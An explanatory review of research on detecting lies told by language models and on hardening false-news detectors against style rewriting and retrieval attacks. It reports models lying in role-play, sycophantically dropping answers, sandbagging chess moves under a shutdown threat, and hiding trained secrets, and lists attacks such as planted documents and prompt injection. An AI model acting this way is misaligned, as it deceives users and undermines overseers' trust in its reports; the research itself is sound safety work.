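When a language model makes a false statement, it may be lying or it may be mistaken. To tell the difference, researchers need to establish what the model believes. Whether models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so researchers usually treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a different one.

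### What counts as a lie

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of 1,500 examples on this idea. They compare the model's statement *S*, its belief *B* and the truth *T*. The model is mistaken if *B* ≠ *T*, and it has lied if *S* ≠ *B*, even if *S* is true. To find *B*, they ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief, and nothing it says on the subject counts as a lie. To get *S*, they give the model a reason to say something false, such as a job as a spokesperson for a troubled company.

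Sometimes the model's belief comes from the prompt rather than from training. In one scenario, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who knows about an incident at a secure site, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. If the model says there hasn't, its answer contradicts the information in the prompt.

Among ten leading models from 2024 and early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across a larger set of models, those with more training compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60).

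Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to make someone believe *S*, but they build that intent into the scenarios and don't check for it in each answer. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) drop the requirement and count as a lie any false statement that the model believes to be false. A model's lie in this research is therefore not always deception.

A model can also reveal a belief by acting on it. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume either that every user was a woman or that every user was a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked one of these models to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. On new questions where gender was relevant, models built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the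 trained belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so 78% of the time.

This kind of evidence is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To label a statement as a lie, researchers must show that the model believes what it denies, which is itself lie detection. They can therefore label only the lies they already have some way to expose, and detectors may do worse on the others.

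### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Simpler explanations often fit what the model wrote.

Behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex. A dog may whine at the door and then play in the garden because whining has got it outside before, without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be reacting only to the name. A poker player who bluffs, however, would play differently if he thought his opponent could see through the bluff. Researchers can't separate the two from a single transcript, so they have to change what the other party appears to know and see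 whether the behaviour changes.

Role-play is another possibility. In the secret service scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro began "I snap to attention" and described its own expression before assuring the President that all was well. That reads like fiction, and writing a character who lies isn't lying. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would most likely write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

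A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity under questioning, but it did not when they told it to pretend to be Qwen. Being told that it was Qwen may have changed its belief, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

These problems are harder to resolve for models than for animals. A biologist can assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer what it believes from its actions. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a conversation it can act only by making more statements.

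### Lies a model produces and lies scripted for it

In 2025 Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, a collection for testing lie detectors on models that researchers had prompted or trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, two leading kinds of detector had a balanced accuracy close to 50% in many of its settings.

Faulty labels may explain part of this. In one setting, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question about viruses will help build a biological weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model had answered correctly without that claim in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried an early version of this prompt on Gemma 3 27B, which often gave a wrong letter and then said it had done so to frustrate the user. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say so. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the official answers.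 It disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, perhaps because models change their answers more readily when the official one is wrong.

Researchers also suspected the training data, because many detectors learn from off-policy lies, which the model didn't produce itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which the prompt tells the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive and researchers then insert a sentence such as "The blue whale is the..." as its reply. The labels are clear, but a detector trained this way could learn to recognise the instruction to deceive, or a sentence that the model would not have written. Neither would help it detect on-policy lies, which the model produces itself. Detectors trained on the hotel reviews could similarly pick up crowdworkers'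 habits.

### Anthropic's test with models' own lies

If scripted lies were the problem, training on models' own lies should fix it. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested this in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open-weight models in 12 settings. The main kinds of lie were:

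| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Factual lie | A model playing a family's spokesperson denies a criminal conviction that it confirms when asked neutrally |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | A chess program facing shutdown if its rating gets too high chooses the wrong move |
| False explanation | After examples in which a star marks the right answer, the model picks a wrong starred answer and justifies it without mentioning the star |
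| Role-play | A company spokesperson blames a recall on packaging, though the prompt mentions possible contamination |
| Sycophancy | The model drops its own answer to agree with a user's mistaken opinion |

The researchers first labelled the answers using simple signals, such as whether a model changed its answer under pressure. GPT-5 then reviewed the transcripts with access to the correct answers and changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the changes concerned sycophancy. The original labels treated every switch towards the user's view as a lie, but adding a user's opinion sometimes made a model switch answers at random.

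They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. They trained each detector on half the kinds of lie and tested it on both halves. The table converts each AUC to the accuracy it would allow under the usual bell-curve assumptions, with equal numbers of lies and truths.

| Detector | AUC | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
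| Gemma 3 before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 fine-tuned, familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 | 88% |
| Gemma 3 fine-tuned, new kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 | 64–68% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | 0.98–0.99 | 93–95% |

On new kinds of lie, the fine-tuned detectors barely beat the same model with a good prompt, and larger prompted models often beat them. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 training examples. Neither longer training nor more kinds of lie in the training data closed the gap. Scripted lies therefore can't fully explain earlier failures, though they may contribute to them.

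Detectors transferred mostly between similar settings. Those trained on a model's false denials of one ability did well on the chess puzzles, where the lie is also about ability. Those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play, even though both sets of scenarios came from MASK.

### Why the detectors learned the setting

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. If the star determined its choice but the explanation drew only on the question, the model invented a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training couldn't teach it to report what it can't detect. Second, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes. GPT-5 changed 46% of the labels in a setting that tested whether models favour text presented as their own. Third, a model playing a spokesperson may hold different beliefs while in the role, in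 which case the contradiction isn't a lie.

The study's examples also suggest a more ordinary reason. The honest and lying versions often differ in their prompts as well as their answers. The lying version of the chess puzzle contains the shutdown threat, and that of the science question contains the star. A detector that learned to spot threats and stars would do very well on familiar kinds of lie and badly on new ones. Comparing lies with honest answers to exactly the same prompts would rule this out.

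The result covers one fine-tuning method, in which the researchers adjusted only a small set of weights added to Gemma 3. Their attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-235B were inconclusive because that model already scored so well. Probes, which don't rely on text alone, have a similar problem. Natarajan and colleagues found that different kinds of deception need different probes.

### How good are the large prompted models?

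An AUC of 0.98 overstates how close the problem is to being solved, because it partly measures knowledge of facts. GPT-5 was instructed to label a statement a lie if it conflicted with the evidence or the known answer, and not to infer intent. A model that has the correct answer can match many of those labels by fact-checking. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective* reports the same weakness in a lie-detection contest, where judges could often check the claims without understanding the model's goals.

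The labels are uncertain too. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on 53 of 65 examples, or 82%. If the other 18% were random errors, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUC of only about 0.82 against GPT-5's labels. The detectors' much higher scores suggest either that this small sample overstates the errors or that they make the same mistakes as GPT-5.

Cooney and colleagues got a very different result when they made fact-checking less useful. They prompted models to lie about trivia, then removed the instruction and showed the conversation to GPT-5.5 Pro. Its balanced accuracy was between 52% and 60% for four models that don't write out their reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, and between 74% and 99% for models with visible reasoning. GPT-5.5 Pro probably knew most of the trivia, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model that gave it knew better, whereas the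 reasoning often does. GPT-5.5 Pro also had to be nearly certain before a verdict counted as "lying", so it may have suspected more lies than these figures show.

The same judge reached 82% on the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to keep secrets. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept only examples in which the secret appeared in the reasoning.

### Compared with human lies

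The drop in accuracy on new kinds of lie resembles the one that Loconte, Russo and colleagues found with human opinions, memories and plans, where accuracy fell to between 49% and 56%. The detectors of models' lies kept slightly more of their accuracy, possibly because most of those lies contradicted a checkable fact, which human lies about private matters often don't.

Researchers can learn more about a model's beliefs than about a person's. They can ask fresh copies of a model the same question hundreds of times, giving only some of the copies a motive to lie, whereas a person would remember being asked before. But a model's beliefs sometimes change when someone rephrases the question, which rarely happens with people.

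Models also confess more readily than one would expect of human liars. When Ren and colleagues took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its last answer was true, its replies agreed with the researchers' labels 83.6% of the time. But confessions aren't always reliable. Cooney and colleagues asked models about four bad habits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to these habits in 18% to 20% of its answers, and two newer Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

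Language models also differ from people in having no known equivalent of strain or guilt. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because lying tends to make them stressed. A general detector of models' lies would need a signal that accompanies lying in every setting, and it isn't clear that one exists. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to give either true or false answers about an author's gender, then asked them unrelated questions about subjects that the Chinese state censors. The training changed the models' answers, but the change was the same whether they had learned to give true answers or false ones.

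## Attempts to make detectors more robust

Nobody has found a signal that accompanies lying in every setting, and a detector trained on pooled corpora seems to learn a separate rule for each domain rather than a general one. Most attempts to make detectors robust aim more narrowly to keep the verdict the same when only the wording changes. Nearly all of them concern false news, so they can help with judging whether a text is accurate, but not whether the writer meant to deceive.

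### Training on restyled copies

Wu and colleagues built SheepDog to resist their own publisher-style attack. It trains on three versions of each article. GPT-3.5 rewrites the original once in a sober tone ("objective and professional" or "neutral") and once in a loud one ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). All three versions make the same claims, so a detector that ignores style should give them the same verdict. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa to minimise the sum of three losses:

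*L* = *L*(news) + *L*(style) + *L*(attribution).

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the original article. The second is a consistency objective:

*L*(style) = ½ [KL(*y*ₛ, *y*) + KL(*y*ₗ, *y*)],

where *y* is the model's verdict on the original, and *y*ₛ and *y*ₗ are its verdicts on the sober and loud copies. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the probabilities in two verdicts. For the third loss, GPT-3.5 says which of four faults each false article has, such as a lack of credible sources or a biased opinion, and SheepDog learns to predict them. True articles automatically count as having no faults, so these labels partly repeat the answer that SheepDog already has in training.

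The table shows macro-F1 on the original articles and under the attack that used CNN and the *National Enquirer*.

| Detector | Articles | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Original | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| SheepDog | Original | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | Attacked | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| SheepDog | Attacked | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| SheepDog without restyled copies | Attacked | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
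| SheepDog without fault labels | Attacked | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

SheepDog performed no worse on unmodified text, and training on restyled copies accounts for almost all of its advantage under attack. That advantage is large only on LUN, where it depends on the tone of the copies. F1 under attack was about 0.86 when the loud copies were all "sensational", but about 0.77 when they were all "emotionally triggering". The attack imitates a tabloid, so SheepDog may do best when its training copies resemble the attack. GPT-3.5 wrote both the copies and the attacks, which could add to the resemblance.

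Consistency alone doesn't make a detector accurate. A model that called every article false would have a consistency loss of zero. The news loss prevents this, but it doesn't make the model check facts. Topics and people's names stay the same when an article is rewritten, so a detector can still use them as shortcuts.

### Choosing the most confusing rewrites

A detector may also memorise a fixed set of tones. Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, therefore search for new ones throughout training. Their method, AdStyle, runs for ten rounds. In each round, GPT-3.5 sees earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones. The program tries each instruction on 30 training articles and gives it the score

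*s* = |AUC − 0.5|.

A score of zero means the current detector can no longer rank false articles above true ones. The researchers avoid instructions that push the AUC far below 0.5, because a reversed ranking suggests the rewriting has changed the content as well as the style.

The program then keeps three of the 30 instructions. It measures the average change *z* that each one makes to the articles' embeddings and rescales it:

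*ẑ* = *z* × (1 − 1.8 |AUC − 0.5|) × *c*.

The middle term is 1 when the detector ranks texts at random and 0.1 when it ranks them perfectly. The last term, *c*, reflects how many of the rewrites a language model judged to have kept their meaning. A clustering method picks three instructions whose *ẑ* values are far apart, so that the rewrites are varied as well as confusing to the detector. One of these instructions was to use "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror".

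AdStyle uses ordinary cross-entropy loss, averaged over originals and rewrites together, with no consistency term. The table gives the average AUC when GPT-3.5 imitated four publishers. Constraint is a set of social media posts about COVID-19.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| SheepDog | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| AdStyle | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |

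AdStyle helped most when training data was scarce. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training articles, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for SheepDog. On unmodified PolitiFact articles, AdStyle scored 0.95, while a detector without special training scored 0.94.

The selection step contributes little. Picking three of the 30 instructions at random lowered the average on PolitiFact only from 0.94 to 0.93, perhaps because an AUC measured on 30 articles has a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to identify the best instruction reliably. Showing GPT-3.5 the earlier scores mattered more, since the average fell to 0.88 without them.

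The test was also milder than Wu and colleagues' attack. Park and colleagues report a separate result for each publisher, which suggests that true and false articles received the same style rather than opposite ones. AUC stays the same when all the scores shift equally, so a detector could give many wrong verdicts without any change in these figures.

### New rewriting models and new attacks

Some of the benefit carries over to rewriting models that were not used in the detector's training. When Gemini Pro rewrote articles in the publishers' styles, the AUC on PolitiFact was 0.91 for AdStyle, 0.89 for SheepDog and 0.83 for a detector without special training. AdStyle also kept an AUC of at least 0.92 when the attacker summarised articles or used a paraphrasing model trained to fool detectors.

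SheepDog's results are less encouraging in tests with a newer rewriting model. *MANTIS* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to change an article's style, emotion, or framing (as public information or as something to share). On PolitiFact, SheepDog's F1 was lower than plain RoBERTa's after each change: 0.80 versus 0.82 for style, 0.85 versus 0.90 for emotion, and 0.76 versus 0.81 for framing. The test set had only 90 articles, so each gap amounts to two to five articles and could be due to chance. On GossipCop's 1,584 test articles, SheepDog's F1 was two or three points higher than RoBERTa's.

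SheepDog did much worse in *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, 2026). When a language model made the sentiment of every GossipCop article neutral, SheepDog recognised 96% of the false articles but only 7% of the true ones. This is surprising because "neutral" was one of the tones used to train it. *MANTIS* did not find this failure, but its emotion test neutralised only the false articles, so a detector that called all neutral text false would have passed.

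Tahmasebi and colleagues' detector, AdSent, removes sentiment from articles instead of learning to ignore it. A language model rewrites every article in a neutral tone, both in training and in use, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classifies the result as real or fake. Its F1 on neutralised articles was 0.88 for PolitiFact and 0.78 for GossipCop. Under Wu and colleagues' publisher attacks on PolitiFact, AdSent scored 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.80 to 0.82 for SheepDog. But when GPT-5 mini rewrote the GossipCop articles, AdSent's accuracy fell from 79% to about 74%.

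Rewriting every text before judging it also takes a lot of computing time. On a set of Chinese social media posts, AdSent used 14 hours of GPU time, while the detector in *MANTIS*, which judges the original text, used 10 minutes. Rewriting can also change the facts. An expert found no factual changes in ten neutral rewrites, but three of ten rewrites with negative sentiment had some, mostly in quotations.

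The *MANTIS* detector takes AdStyle's idea further by choosing the most damaging rewrite separately for each article. GPT-5 mini prepares six versions in advance. At each training step, the program finds the version *v* on which the current detector has the highest loss and combines it with the loss on the original *x*:

*L* = *λ* ℓ(*x*) + (1 − *λ*) max ℓ(*v*).

The original text gets most of the weight (*λ* is between 0.71 and 0.75), which protects accuracy on unmodified text. The table shows how many initially correct verdicts became wrong on at least one of three test rewrites.

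| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.1% | 15.7% |
| SheepDog | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on originals only | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random rewrites | 9.8% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, worst rewrites (*MANTIS*) | 7.5% | 5.1% |

A larger underlying model explains part of the improvement over SheepDog, especially on PolitiFact. On GossipCop, random rewrites hardly helped, but choosing the worst one for each article nearly halved the number of reversals. F1 on the original articles also rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

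However, GPT-5 mini wrote the rewrites for both training and testing. Under Wu and colleagues' publisher attacks, which use a different model and different instructions, F1 on PolitiFact fell from 0.94 to between 0.82 and 0.89. A detector trained on English celebrity news was only 61% accurate on the Chinese posts. Even without an attack or a change of language, it misjudged about a fifth of GossipCop articles, since learning to ignore style doesn't give a model the facts it needs to check a story.

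*Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that machine-text detectors trained on texts paraphrased once also worked well on texts paraphrased twice. Adding twice-paraphrased texts to the training data improved the detectors little.

None of these experiments used personal statements. Training a detector on personal statements in the same way will require rewrites of truthful ones as well as deceptive ones. Otherwise the detector could learn to treat polished prose as a sign of deception, just as Su and colleagues' detectors learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of false news.

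### Moving the cut-off

Changing the cut-off is much cheaper than retraining, but it helps only if the scores still rank truths above lies. Suppose that scores for truths and lies follow two bell curves whose centres are 1.3 standard deviations apart, which gives 74% accuracy. A language model's polished style then raises some or all of the scores by 0.8 standard deviations:

| What rewriting does | Accuracy, old cut-off | Accuracy, best new cut-off | AUC |
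|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Raises every score | 68% | 74% | 0.82 |
| Raises only the lies' scores | 59% | 60% | 0.64 |

Raising the cut-off restores all the lost accuracy if every score rises equally, because the statements stay in the same order. But if only liars reword their statements, many lies score higher than truthful statements. Any cut-off high enough to catch those lies also flags the truthful statements that score below them, so even the best cut-off improves accuracy by just one percentage point.

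The attacks by Pfründer and colleagues fall between these cases. A better cut-off could bring accuracy back to about 70% on texts rewritten by Llama, but only to about 56% on texts rewritten by people, where the AUC was lower.

*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) formalizes this remedy for images. It shows that adding a constant to a detector's scores can correct the cut-off if the new conditions shift the scores of fake images by roughly the same amount. The constant can be estimated from a small labelled sample of the new images. However, the last row of the table also meets that condition, since every lie's score shifts by the same amount. A constant shift therefore justifies using a single correction, but doesn't guarantee that it will recover much accuracy.

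The labelled sample can also be hard to get. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* tested a false-news detector on topics missing from its training data. Average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, fell only from 0.9995 to 0.9475, so the detector still ranked articles well. But the old cut-off was unusable, and choosing a new one required labelled articles on the new topics, which users wouldn't normally have.

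### Evidence from outside the text

A detector that has been retrained or given a new cut-off still has only the text to judge. Retrieval gives it documents to check the claims against, and a reader who could look things up did better than one who couldn't. In *Toward a Safer Web* (2025), a Llama model with retrieval accurately detected false claims even after the claims had been translated, summarised or converted into multiple-choice questions, while models that relied on what they had learned in training did poorly.

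Retrieval mainly helps determine whether a claim is false, but it can also provide evidence of intent when the writer is very unlikely to have been mistaken. A page on camel biology can show that humps don't store water, but many people honestly believe they do. If bank records show that the person who wrote the café statement spent that evening in another city, an innocent explanation is much less likely. In the earlier formula, *b*, the share of honest statements with such an error, is then close to zero, so finding the error greatly raises the odds of a lie.

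Retrieval also gives an attacker new targets. The survey by Wei and colleagues describes several:

- Attackers plant false documents in the collection that a fact-checking system searches, sometimes written for one particular claim.
- They alter documents, for instance with deliberate typos, so that the search ranks them higher.
- They reword the claim itself so that the system searches for the wrong thing.
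- They hide instructions to the language model in the text it has to judge (prompt injection).

A detector that searches for evidence and reasons in several steps can carry an early error through to its verdict. Style-based detectors don't have this weakness, so adding retrieval replaces some risks with others. Retrieval also can't help when there is no record to check a claim against, as with most private conversations.

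Questioning the author is a more direct way to test intent. An interviewer can make lying harder, for instance by asking for the events in reverse order, which should be more difficult for someone keeping an invented story consistent than for someone remembering what happened. Loconte and colleagues cite an average accuracy of 71% for interviews that raise mental effort in this way, compared with 56% for standard ones. The method requires access to the author, which a website checking thousands of reviews rarely has. Lying is also probably easier when the questions are written, because the liar can take time over the answers or have a language model draft them.

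Account and network data show how a text spreads and what else its author has posted. An account that posts six hotel reviews in a day may be part of an organised campaign, however sincere each review sounds. This is indirect evidence of intent, but it concerns the account more than any one statement. A false rumour can also spread in the same pattern whether or not the people sharing it believe it.

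Attackers can fake this evidence too. Wei and colleagues describe bots that learn when to post without being caught, and false profiles designed to look human. Some attacks add comments to a news story to mislead the detector. These can be existing comments by real users, if carefully chosen. In *CogniDir* (2025), malicious comments cut the F1 of a prompted Qwen 2.5 model with 32 billion parameters from 0.831 to 0.282 on a collection of Chinese posts. The paper's own detector, which trains on such comments, lost less accuracy, much as SheepDog benefits from training on restyled articles.

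### People and detectors together

Having a person review a detector's verdicts can lower accuracy. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's study, letting people overrule a classifier cut accuracy from 69% to chance. Letting them adjust its score only within set limits neither lowered accuracy nor improved it. Truth bias may explain the drop, since people tended to overturn verdicts of deception.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues found that people followed a detector less often the higher its confidence, particularly when it classified a statement as deceptive. Here too, human involvement either lowered accuracy or made no difference. If the detector's confidence was even roughly calibrated, people were most often rejecting the verdicts most likely to be right.

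A simple calculation shows why overruling is risky. Suppose the detector is right 69% of the time, the person 54%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the detector is right in

0.69 × 0.46 / (0.69 × 0.46 + 0.31 × 0.54) ≈ 65%

of cases, so a person who overrules it usually makes the verdict worse. Even an ideal weighting of the two opinions would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point under the bell-curve model.

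People can contribute more if they do something other than guess who is lying. Judges who rated only detail in Verschuere and colleagues' studies were about 66% accurate. Combining their ratings with the detector, which is 69% accurate, could raise accuracy to as much as 74% if the two were independent, but they probably overlap because detectors also respond to detail. Outside evidence helps more. A person with access to records who is right 80% of the time would be right in 64% of disagreements with the detector, so overruling it would be worthwhile.

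People can't check every text, so a detector's output often determines which ones they see. Showing them only the texts that the detector is unsure about would fail under the style attacks that Singh and colleagues studied, because the models stayed confident when they were wrong and the disguised articles would never reach a person. Singh and colleagues recommend against using a model's confidence to decide what happens to text that someone may have restyled, and suggest extra scrutiny for emotional writing. But checking emotional writing would miss false news rewritten in a calm tone, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the articles that the detector confidently accepts.
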